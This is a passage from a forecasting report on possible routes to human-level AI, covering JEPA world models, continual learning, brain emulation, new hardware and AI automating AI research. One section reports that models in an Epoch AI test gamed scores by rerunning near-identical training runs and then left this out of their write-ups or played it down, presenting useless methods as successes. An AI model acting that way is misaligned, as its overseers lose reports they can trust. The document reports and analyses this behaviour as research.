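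To act, the system encodes a picture of the goal. It then predicts the results of many random sequences of actions, keeps the ones that end nearest the goal, varies them and repeats the process. It carries out only the first few actions of the best plan before observing its surroundings again, because its predictions get less accurate the further ahead they reach.

This network has only 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor (GPU). It plans in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as a rival built on a large vision model. Its prediction error rose much more when an object teleported than when one changed colour, which suggests that it had learned something about how objects move. It did worse than its rivals on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues add that it can plan only a short way ahead and that it needs recordings that include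 the actions.

A much larger system, Meta's V-JEPA 2, learned from more than a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). Its five best guesses at a person's next action in a kitchen video then included the correct one about 40% of the time. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that after training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, the system could control a robot arm and handle objects in unfamiliar places, though people had to supply intermediate goals. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), it plans each action in about 16 seconds, while a comparable system that generates pixels takes about four minutes. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the planning performance of such systems "promising yet still limited".

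JEPA's main appeal is that it might give machines the understanding of the physical world that LeCun thinks text cannot provide. There is some evidence that language models lack this understanding. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which a model learned from turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, which suggests that it had no usable map of the city. But the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom 蒋 also cites, says that "world model" has come to stand for everything current AI lacks, and that nobody knows whether an internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

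JEPA still needs enormous amounts of data. V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times the 16,000 hours that LeCun estimates a four-year-old has been awake. JEPA also does not by itself let a system keep learning after training. The published tests involve video and robots, so they provide little evidence of how well JEPA handles the abstract reasoning at which language models are strongest.

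JEPA may also be closer to current designs than LeCun's criticism of those designs suggests. LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor are both transformers, and V-JEPA 2's encoder can give a language model the visual information it needs to answer questions about video. If JEPA works, developers of language models could adopt it without starting over.

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion, which gives him the money for a larger test. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Michael Rabbat, the company's vice-president for world models, said it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans. The investment makes a serious attempt more likely, but it is not evidence that the attempt will work.

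### Learning after training

Developers can't simply keep training a network while people use it. The same weights contribute to many skills, so training on new material changes weights that older skills depend on, and the network loses those skills. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Remedies include mixing old examples into the new training, protecting the weights that matter most to old skills, and adding weights for new skills.

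Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, then another two, and so on through 2,000 pairs. Its accuracy fell from 89% on early pairs to 77% on the last, about as accurate as a far simpler linear method. They largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a few little-used units to random weights.

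Language models can already teach themselves new facts to some extent. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. Without the passage in front of it, the model answered 47% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself. But its accuracy on earlier passages fell as it studied new ones.

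Titans, a design that Google researchers published around the end of 2024, updates only the weights of a small memory network as it processes text. The weights change most when the text is surprising. Titans can handle texts of more than two million tokens, but its developers tested it on long texts, and handling those is much easier than getting better at a job over several months.

Such methods address the clearest gap between current systems and people. But researchers can already try them, so by the test used earlier they are refinements of current designs. If one of them produced a machine that learned on the job as well as people do, that would be evidence that current designs suffice. The fallback should include only methods of continual learning that need an idea nobody has had, because otherwise the same success would be counted twice.

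### Combining networks with explicit rules

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry is a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic program. The symbolic program first deduces everything it can from the diagram. If that doesn't solve the problem, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the program runs again. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The symbolic program solved 14 without the language model, and the combination solved 25.

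With a proof checker such as Lean, a neural network writes a whole proof and the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. *From AGI to ASI* lists a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, among recent achievements. The checker stops small errors from building up over a long argument, and symbolic rules apply to every value of a variable, the ability Gary Marcus thinks ordinary networks lack.

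These results come from mathematics, where people can state the rules exactly, but nobody has such rules for running a hospital or judging whether a colleague is upset. Researchers on the Cyc project, which began in 1984, spent decades writing down common-sense knowledge by hand, and the system never came close to human-level intelligence. Even in mathematics the symbolic part may not be essential, since the models that reached gold-medal standard in 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

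Some robotics researchers now combine symbolic methods with JEPA. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses symbolic descriptions and learned predictions about whole skills to plan long tasks, and *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) makes the predictor itself partly symbolic. These hybrids might help with JEPA's difficulty in planning far ahead. Like most known methods of continual learning, they add to the fallback only if they need a new idea to work at human level.

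### Working out how the brain learns

An engineer who knew how the brain learns would not need to copy what an adult brain has learned. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, develops this idea in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He argues that more than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex and cerebellum, starts life with nothing useful in it and acquires its abilities by learning. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains innate machinery for things like hunger, pain and social drives, and steers the learning by rewarding some outcomes over others. On this view, engineers could build human-level AI from the learning algorithm and a rough substitute for the innate rewards, without knowing how any particular adult's neurons connect.

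The cortex gives this idea some support because it looks fairly similar throughout, even though different regions handle sight, language and planning. When neuroscientists rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the region that normally handles sound, that region developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In people blind from an early age, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille. Both findings suggest that a region's function depends heavily on the input it receives.

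The size of the genome is another reason, though far from conclusive, to expect a compact algorithm. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of information, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify each connection and must instead specify rules by which connections grow and change. But 750 megabytes is still enough for a very complicated design, so the genome's size doesn't show that a few principles explain the brain.

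Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain has one main learning algorithm to find. *The atoms of neural computation* (Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, 2014) argues that the cortex may combine many different elementary operations instead of repeating a single circuit. Anthony Zador's *A critique of pure learning* (2019) argues that animals owe most of their behaviour to innate wiring, which evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years and compressed into the genome. If Zador is right, children learn so quickly partly because their brains already have the right structure, and engineers would have to recover that structure too. Byrnes can reply that regions of the cortex share an algorithm but differ in their settings. Nobody knows how many settings there are or how precisely engineers would need to match them.

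A machine that learned as the brain does would need far less data than current designs and, unlike them, would keep learning throughout its life. No other new design promises to fix both faults so directly. But nobody knows the brain's learning algorithm, and there is no reliable way to measure how close anyone is to finding it. Its code might be short, in which case one good insight could bring human-level AI much sooner than the slow progress of neuroscience suggests, but the search could also last a century. Mice have a cortex too but lack human-level intelligence, so the algorithm would probably also need a great deal of computing power and suitable rewards.

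### Copying a whole brain

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the steps for copying a brain in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Researchers would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and scan them. Software would trace the neurons and their connections from slice to slice, and a computer would then simulate the resulting network along with a body and an environment. The computing power required depends on how much detail the simulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain would take 10¹⁸ operations per second with simple models of neurons that send electrical pulses, and 10²² with models of the electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron.

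*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews recent developments and uses the word "emulation" only for a model that behaves like the original brain for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory, unless the writer had forgotten it.

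The table compares progress in four species. It draws on the 2025 report and on *Building Brains on a Computer*, a later essay by Schons, the report's project lead. The cost of the worm's map is the number of neurons multiplied by the original cost per neuron. The other costs are estimates for future maps, assuming software takes over almost all the checking.

| | Worm | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
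|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the nervous system (worm) or brain | 300 | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Wiring map | Complete | Complete | About 0.2% of the brain | Less than a millionth of the brain |
| Neurons recorded at once | About half | Tens of thousands | About 1 million | Very small samples, in patients |
| What models reproduce | Crawling and simple navigation | Parts of feeding and grooming | Activity in small regions | Activity at full scale, with guessed wiring |
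| Cost of a wiring map | About $5 million | Low hundreds of thousands of dollars | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | About $100 billion |

A complete map of a fly's brain has existed since 2024. In September 2026, researchers published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the largest brain map to date. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

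Brain mapping has become much cheaper. The first worm map, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, a human map would still cost $8.6 trillion. Most of the labour goes into checking the software's tracing, which can take a person 40 hours or more for a single mouse neuron. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that checking a whole mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released a tracing program that cuts the human work by a factor of about 80, and another group is giving each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins so that software can tell neurons apart. Schons now thinks a mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million.

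Simulating a human brain is closer to being possible than mapping one. Schons estimates that 20,000 GPUs could hold a human brain made of very simple neurons. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, but only for about five minutes of brain activity. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, mostly because of the time it took to move data between chips. The larger problem was that the researchers had to guess the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show individual cells, so they had no way to make the network work like a human brain.

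### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A wiring map shows which neurons connect and how many connections they share. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that the map omits the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell. Electron microscopes also reveal little about the chemicals that alter how whole circuits behave. In the worm, researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their connections.

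A 2024 model reproduced some of the activity of a fly's brain using little more than its wiring map. Researchers gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of contacts by one constant. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as in a real fly. But Mineault notes that brains are very alike from one fly to the next and that wiring determines much of what flies do, whereas learning matters far more in the mammalian cortex. Success with flies may therefore be weaker evidence about human brains than the similarity of the method suggests.

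Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence that a model has copied a brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and his colleagues connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body through a trained neural network. The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs, because the trained network had learned to turn almost any signals into walking. Mineault finds a similar problem in most of the popular fly-brain demonstrations whose code he could examine, including a virtual fly that plays a video game. The fly's creator said it was overtrained on a single piece of music.

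Researchers get better evidence when they compare activity inside the model with activity in a living animal. 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that a team at a neuroscience conference in November 2026 presented a digital fly whose wiring is connected to 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles. When the researchers prompted it to turn, the artificial neurons that carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord became active in patterns similar to those in real flies. Activating these neurons made the digital fly turn as it walked.

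The most serious omission for human-level AI is plasticity, the way connections change with experience. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of 139,255 fly neurons that controls a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that the model has no rules for changing its connections and so can't form memories. A human emulation with the same limitation might talk sensibly but would never learn a new job, which is a more severe form of a fault that critics find in current designs. A complete emulation would avoid every fault on the critics' list, because it would learn, remember and reason by whatever means people use.

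People often complain that nobody has emulated even a worm, although researchers have had its wiring diagram for 40 years. Schons replies that the worm is small but unusually hard to record, because its body twists faster than software can track its neurons. The best recordings cover about half its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves freely. The worm is therefore a poorer guide to how hard other brains are to emulate than its size suggests. But human brains are even harder to record, since no known method can follow billions of neurons deep inside living tissue. Researchers would have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape and chemistry, which Schons calls speculative. They can test that method only in small animals at first, and they don't yet know which chemical details they need.

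Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he optimistically estimates that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human date 20 to 50 years later. Even the optimistic human budget assumes that prices keep falling, since he estimates that a human wiring map would cost $100 billion with equipment at current prices. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* similarly reports that scientists expect success in a few decades. These are guesses by people in the field, but even the optimistic ones give human emulation almost no chance of arriving by 2035, so it contributes to the fallback only after that.

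More money and people could bring those dates forward. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation worldwide. But the European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013, missed several of its original goals despite a budget of roughly €1 billion, though it did produce useful tools and data. Schons also doubts that AI will speed up the whole process, because much of it is slow physical work on tissue.

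### Whether emulation could come first

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Age of Em* (2016) that brain emulation would probably arrive before any other kind of human-level AI. He compared it to moving old software to a new computer. A programmer can write an emulator that imitates the old machine and then run the software without understanding how it works. Similarly, engineers would need good models of each type of brain cell but no theory of thought. They would rely on scanners and computers that were already improving.

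Hanson's case also depends on progress in other kinds of AI being slow. He asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had moved towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way, and most had seen no acceleration. At that rate, reaching human level would take two to four centuries, while he thought emulation was likely within about a century.

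AI has since advanced much faster than those answers implied. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* now considers nearly the opposite question, whether emulations could arrive early enough to reduce the risks of the move to superintelligence. But if current designs stalled and nobody found a better idea, other AI might still progress as slowly as Hanson expected, and emulation could then arrive first. His argument is therefore more relevant to the fallback, which describes this situation, than to the overall forecast.

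Hanson may have underestimated how much theory emulation requires. Researchers still don't know which features of brain cells an emulation must copy, so they can't yet choose what to scan. The experiments that answer this question could also reveal how the brain learns. Engineers might then build a machine on the same principles long before anyone could afford to scan a human brain, so progress towards emulation could lead to Byrnes's kind of AI first.

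### Different hardware

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain in their circuits. They place memory next to the units that use it, whereas ordinary chips keep moving data between memory and processor. Each unit works only when a pulse arrives. In 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, the largest such system at the time, which holds up to 1.15 billion artificial neurons and uses at most 2,600 watts. The brain runs 86 billion far more complicated neurons on about 20 watts, or roughly 10,000 times less power per neuron.

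A neuromorphic chip can make computation more efficient, but it doesn't supply an ability that current designs lack. An ordinary computer can simulate the chip's circuits, however slowly, so any learning method that works on the chip would also work on an ordinary computer. This would not hold for a device that used noncomputational physics of the kind Roger Penrose proposes, but no existing chip does that. The added efficiency could matter a good deal to brain emulation, because moving data is its main computing bottleneck. It would matter less to the search for an unknown learning algorithm.

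Living neurons come with the brain's own learning rules, which engineers could use without understanding them. For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes. Some electrodes signalled the ball's position in a simple version of Pong, and the activity of other neurons moved the paddle. The cultures received a regular pulse after a hit and unpredictable noise after a miss. Within five minutes, they kept the ball in play for longer, apparently because their activity changed in ways that made the noise less frequent. Any ordinary computer can also learn Pong, and other neuroscientists strongly objected to the word "sentience".

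A human brain has about 100,000 times as many neurons as those cultures, and adding cells would not reproduce its structure. Larger clumps of lab-grown brain tissue lack working blood vessels, so cells near the centre die. They also lack the organised regions and senses through which a child's brain develops. Cultured neurons could in principle supply the missing ability to learn continually from little data, but have so far learned only very simple tasks. For now they are more useful for studying how neurons learn than for building a thinking machine.

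## Whether today's AI can find the design that replaces it

Current designs might lead to human-level AI even if they can never reach it themselves. AI companies already use their models for a good deal of AI research. A model that couldn't run a hospital might still be good enough at research to discover a design that could. The search for a new design would then no longer depend on people alone, and might go much faster than the history of the field suggests.

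Sarma and colleagues report a more pessimistic view that current designs will fall short of human-level AI and will also be unable to invent the architectures that would succeed. Both failures could have the same cause. If current models do well only on problems that resemble their training data, they will cope badly with unfamiliar situations and struggle to find an idea absent from that data. Other faults would interfere less with finding a new design. A model that can't get better at a job over several months might still produce a good idea in an afternoon for someone else to use.

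### What a new design requires

AI is much better at some parts of AI research than at others. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Three broader categories are enough here: running experiments, refining known methods and originating new ideas.

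Models can already run experiments with little help. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI gave Sol a short prompt, and Sol found suitable training settings, chose the GPUs and ran the script that post-trained Luna. Post-training is all the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, and much of it is reinforcement learning.

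AI can also refine known methods, sometimes better than people can. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) describes how a system called TTT-Discover improved a small program that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, runs on its chips. The new version beat the best human-written one by more than 15%. The engineers who set the task said its strategy resembled that of the best human programmers, "but executed better".

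The same essay contrasts such gains with deeper contributions by people. One of its examples is Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's weights. In October 2024, Muon cut the record in a public speed contest for training a small language model from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. But even Muon made training faster without giving networks an ability they had lacked, so it falls well short of what this report means by a new design.

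A new design requires an idea that no engineer could write down today, then experiments to show that the idea works and many refinements to make it practical. An AI that was good only at experiments and refinements could shorten those later stages, but someone else would still have to come up with the idea.

### A test of invention

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether models can make a discovery of their own. It asked two models to invent a post-training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which people had recently published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

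In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program receives a low score, which doesn't tell it what went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the paper that introduced SDPO, makes use of the error message as well:

1. The model attempts a problem, for example by writing a program.
2. The program runs and produces feedback, such as an error message.
3. The same model looks at its attempt again with the feedback in view, and works out how probable each token should have been.
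4. Training moves the model towards those revised probabilities, so that next time it does better without the feedback.

The model therefore acts as its own teacher. Older methods that give such detailed guidance need a stronger model to provide it.

Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 GPU-hours each, which cost thousands of dollars. Without internet access, the models had to think of ideas, program them, analyse the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up. Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, so it tested those too, although their training data probably included the SDPO paper.

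| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably from training | The highest score, but below SDPO's |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably from training | Tried SDPO, then abandoned it |
| Claude Fable 5, second experiment | Had the paper's text | Below SDPO's score |

On a generous reading, Sol's figure would be 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower. The 15% figure compares scores after similar amounts of time. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

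Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Because scores vary by chance, the best score can improve this way even if the method is useless. If chance moves the score by about one point in a typical run, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about one and a half points too high. The models' records show that they understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

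The newer models' results are harder to interpret. Astra's account of its work never mentioned SDPO, but Astra had searched the starting code for that name and then rebuilt part of the method. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory, so the score is no evidence that Astra can invent. Astra also failed to match SDPO despite remembering it, which shows that it has trouble carrying out ideas as well as having them. Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO after several discouraging experiments, as people also do with good ideas.

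SDPO is a new way to train an existing kind of model, so by the test used earlier it refines current designs. Models that could not find it with this budget seem unlikely to find something deeper with the same budget. But the comparison is harsher than it looks, because Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded, and most research projects don't. A capable human researcher given 3,000 GPU-hours and told to invent something as good as SDPO would probably fail too. To show that the models are worse than people at invention, someone would have to give people the same assignment. The results show only that these models couldn't produce a discovery of this size on demand. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

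### Two unpublished questions

A published method is a convenient target for a test, but much research starts with a question and no agreed measure of success. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by Kirgis and colleagues, describes a July 2026 test of this harder kind. Agents built on leading models had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The papers' authors then graded the answers.

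The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. One fault was that the agents ignored explicit instructions. A person who did that on a research project might still produce good code and useful measurements, but would be measuring the wrong thing.

The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have memorised them. This avoids the problem that spoiled Epoch AI's tests of newer models. The graders also knew their subjects far better than an ordinary reviewer would. But they had spent months on their own answers and may have been slow to accept a different one. Two papers are also a very small sample.

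Other evidence suggests that agents sometimes succeed at research, but not reliably. In one run of *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks from published papers, an agent beat the solution in a paper that a major conference had highlighted. Most of the time the agents were impatient, managed their time badly and put too much faith in weak hypotheses. They also struggled to coordinate several experiments at once. These look like failures of research management, and better training might fix some of them. The models tested were also several generations behind those of December 2026.

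Unreliable agents could still find a new design if companies ran thousands of them and recognised the one that succeeded. Recognising it would be harder if the agents that failed also reported success, as both of Epoch AI's agents did.

### What faster progress at the companies shows

The companies' own data give a more favourable impression of AI research than these tests do. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text before any post-training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI's abilities come mainly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly harness what the predictor has learned. If so, better prediction is a good sign of progress in general. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, measures it by the pretraining loss:

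Loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *x*ᵢ is the *i*th token of a text that the model has not seen, and *N* is the number of tokens. The formula averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that came next. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms averaged over tokens, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

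Most of the fall in loss is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 OpenAI models whose loss OpenAI had measured on part of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then seven times as fast from February 2026, by about 0.156 a year.

This shows that OpenAI's models got better at prediction much faster, but not why. A company can lower the loss without a new design, by using a larger network, more or better data or a more efficient training rule, or by fixing something that was holding training back. We also can't tell from the loss whether a person or an AI thought of the improvement.

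The change of pace may have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a commentary on the METR analysis, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. In March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years' worth of human ideas at once, and then used computing power it previously couldn't use well. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but thinks it should be the default unless another explanation proves better. It would explain a sudden fall even if AI systems had contributed nothing to the research.

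Part of the change could also come from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons between models from before and after the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The post doubts this but says it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

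The loss also misses a great deal of progress because it measures a model before reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code well (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same loss still improved over time, at about half the rate of the best such models (Ivanov, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*).

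A new design's advantages might not show up in the loss. Yann LeCun's proposed system predicts abstract summaries instead of tokens, so its loss couldn't be compared with a language model's. A system that learned on the job might start with an ordinary loss and overtake its rivals after six months of work. A steep fall in the loss is better evidence that current designs can still improve, and so may suffice, than that a successor is near.

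In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside researchers examined internal records to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Cotra (2026), summarising their findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI's own work was probably the main reason the faster pace continued.

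Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers for progress to double. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods, which Anthropic calls compute multipliers. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally:

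Rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Making discoveries two to three times as fast with the same chips requires labour to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about twelve times.

A tenfold gain in researchers' productivity is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is of little use in research, but it could come entirely from faster programming, faster experiments and more refinements. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell whether any of Anthropic's AI systems originated an important idea. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

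### The comparison with mathematics

Some people expect AI to start originating such ideas soon because of its progress in mathematics. Pachocki thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive in an "avalanche" like the one in mathematics as soon as 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the same comparison in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He saw the speed of AI's advance in mathematics as a major reason to expect AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

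A famous unsolved problem has no solution in the training data, so a model that solves one has done more than repeat what it read. This weakens the pessimists' case. They can reply, perhaps correctly, that the proof combines known techniques in a new and very long arrangement. But the transformer also combined known parts, including attention, which researchers had already used with older networks. If its replacement is also a new arrangement of known parts, success in mathematics suggests that AI could find it.

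Mathematics differs from AI research mainly in how quickly and easily people can check an idea. The community that maintains the proof checker Lean certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, one day after the Anthropic mathematician who had found it with Claude released it. A proof that passes such a check is correct, whoever or whatever wrote it. To learn whether an AI architecture will reach human level, someone has to build it, train it and see what it does, because no program can certify this from a description.

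Early trials of an architecture can take little compute, though. The larger version of the original transformer trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, or about 670 GPU-hours. That is less than a quarter of what Epoch AI gave each model, and the chips were much slower. Google's researchers also tried many variants, so the whole project used more. Still, an idea as important as the transformer could first show promise using a small fraction of the compute that companies can now give an AI agent.

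A small trial can't show how an idea will work in a model a million times larger. The first transformers translated between languages better than earlier systems, but nobody could have concluded from this that larger versions would one day write software. Other ideas look good in small experiments but lose their advantage as models grow.

This matters when AI produces ideas in bulk. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 designs, one of which would work at full size, and a small trial passes 90% of good designs and 5% of bad ones. About 50 bad designs will pass, and the good one probably will too. If each full-sized trial costs $100 million, testing them all costs about $5 billion. A proof checker would have rejected all the bad ones. Honest reports from the AI would help narrow the list, but the models in Epoch AI's test presented useless methods as successes.

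Cotra's simple model similarly implies that if AI made research labour a hundred times more productive but the supply of chips for experiments stayed the same, discoveries would come only ten times as fast. Labour probably matters less than the model assumes when ideas need very large trials, so the gain in those cases would be smaller.

Checking also affects how well AI learns to do research. A model can learn from small machine-learning experiments much as it learns from checked proofs, since a program can measure whether a change lowered the loss. But this trains it to refine existing designs. It would get very few examples of how to judge whether a strange new architecture deserved another two years of work, and the answers would come late.

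It is also unclear what the AI should look for. A mathematician trying to prove a conjecture knows exactly what the proof has to establish. Researchers can't yet describe what current designs lack nearly as precisely, and they have no reliable test of whether a model has generalised beyond its training. The comparison with mathematics works much better for faults that someone can specify. For example, networks can forget old skills while learning new ones, and an AI could test thousands of remedies for this on small networks. If the obstacle to human-level AI turns out to be as well defined as that, today's AI has a reasonable chance of finding the solution.

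### If people still have to supply the idea

Even if the pessimists are right that current AI will never originate a new design, it could still help people find one. A researcher with an unusual idea may need months to program it and run enough experiments to convince anyone else. If AI agents can do that work in a week, people can test more unusual ideas, including ones no company would have paid a team to try. Progress would then be limited by how quickly people come up with ideas, but people have come up with every important architecture so far.

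The earlier example puts the probability of human-level AI by 2035 at 15% if current designs fall short. Suppose, for illustration, that this figure combines two cases. There is a 20% chance that current AI, though insufficient, can originate the missing idea, and human-level AI then has a 35% chance of arriving by 2035. Otherwise people have to supply the idea, with AI's help, and the chance is 10%:

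0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.15

Someone who became certain that the pessimists were right would lower the 15% to 10%, and their overall probability for 2035 would fall from 37% to 34%. Becoming certain that current AI could come up with the idea would instead raise the 15% to 35% and the overall probability to 49%.

These calculations fix the probability that current designs suffice at 40%, but the same evidence would often change that number too. An AI that made a major discovery about architectures would have done some of the hardest intellectual work there is, which would be a reason to think current designs can do the rest. To estimate the 20% properly, a forecaster has to assume that current designs have stalled below human level despite everything they achieved in 2026, and then ask whether systems with that unknown weakness could find the remedy. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence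 about that situation than about the prospects of current designs in general.

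## Whether several routes make success likely

People who expect human-level AI often argue that there are several routes to it and that it would be surprising if all of them failed. Those who give a high fallback (the probability of human-level AI if current designs fall short) usually rely on this argument.

### From Vinge to Bostrom

The computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave an early version of this argument at a NASA symposium, in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and he listed four ways it could happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. Vinge relied mainly on the steady improvement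 of computer hardware, but he called the variety of means "another reason for having confidence that the event will occur".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same inference in a 2014 article for The Conversation. He wrote that several paths should eventually lead to human-level machine intelligence, though nobody knows which will get there first. Programmers might borrow a few principles from the brain, work from pure mathematics, rely on brute computing power or copy a whole brain. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, states that multiple paths make it "more likely that we will get there somehow".

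The argument has four premises:

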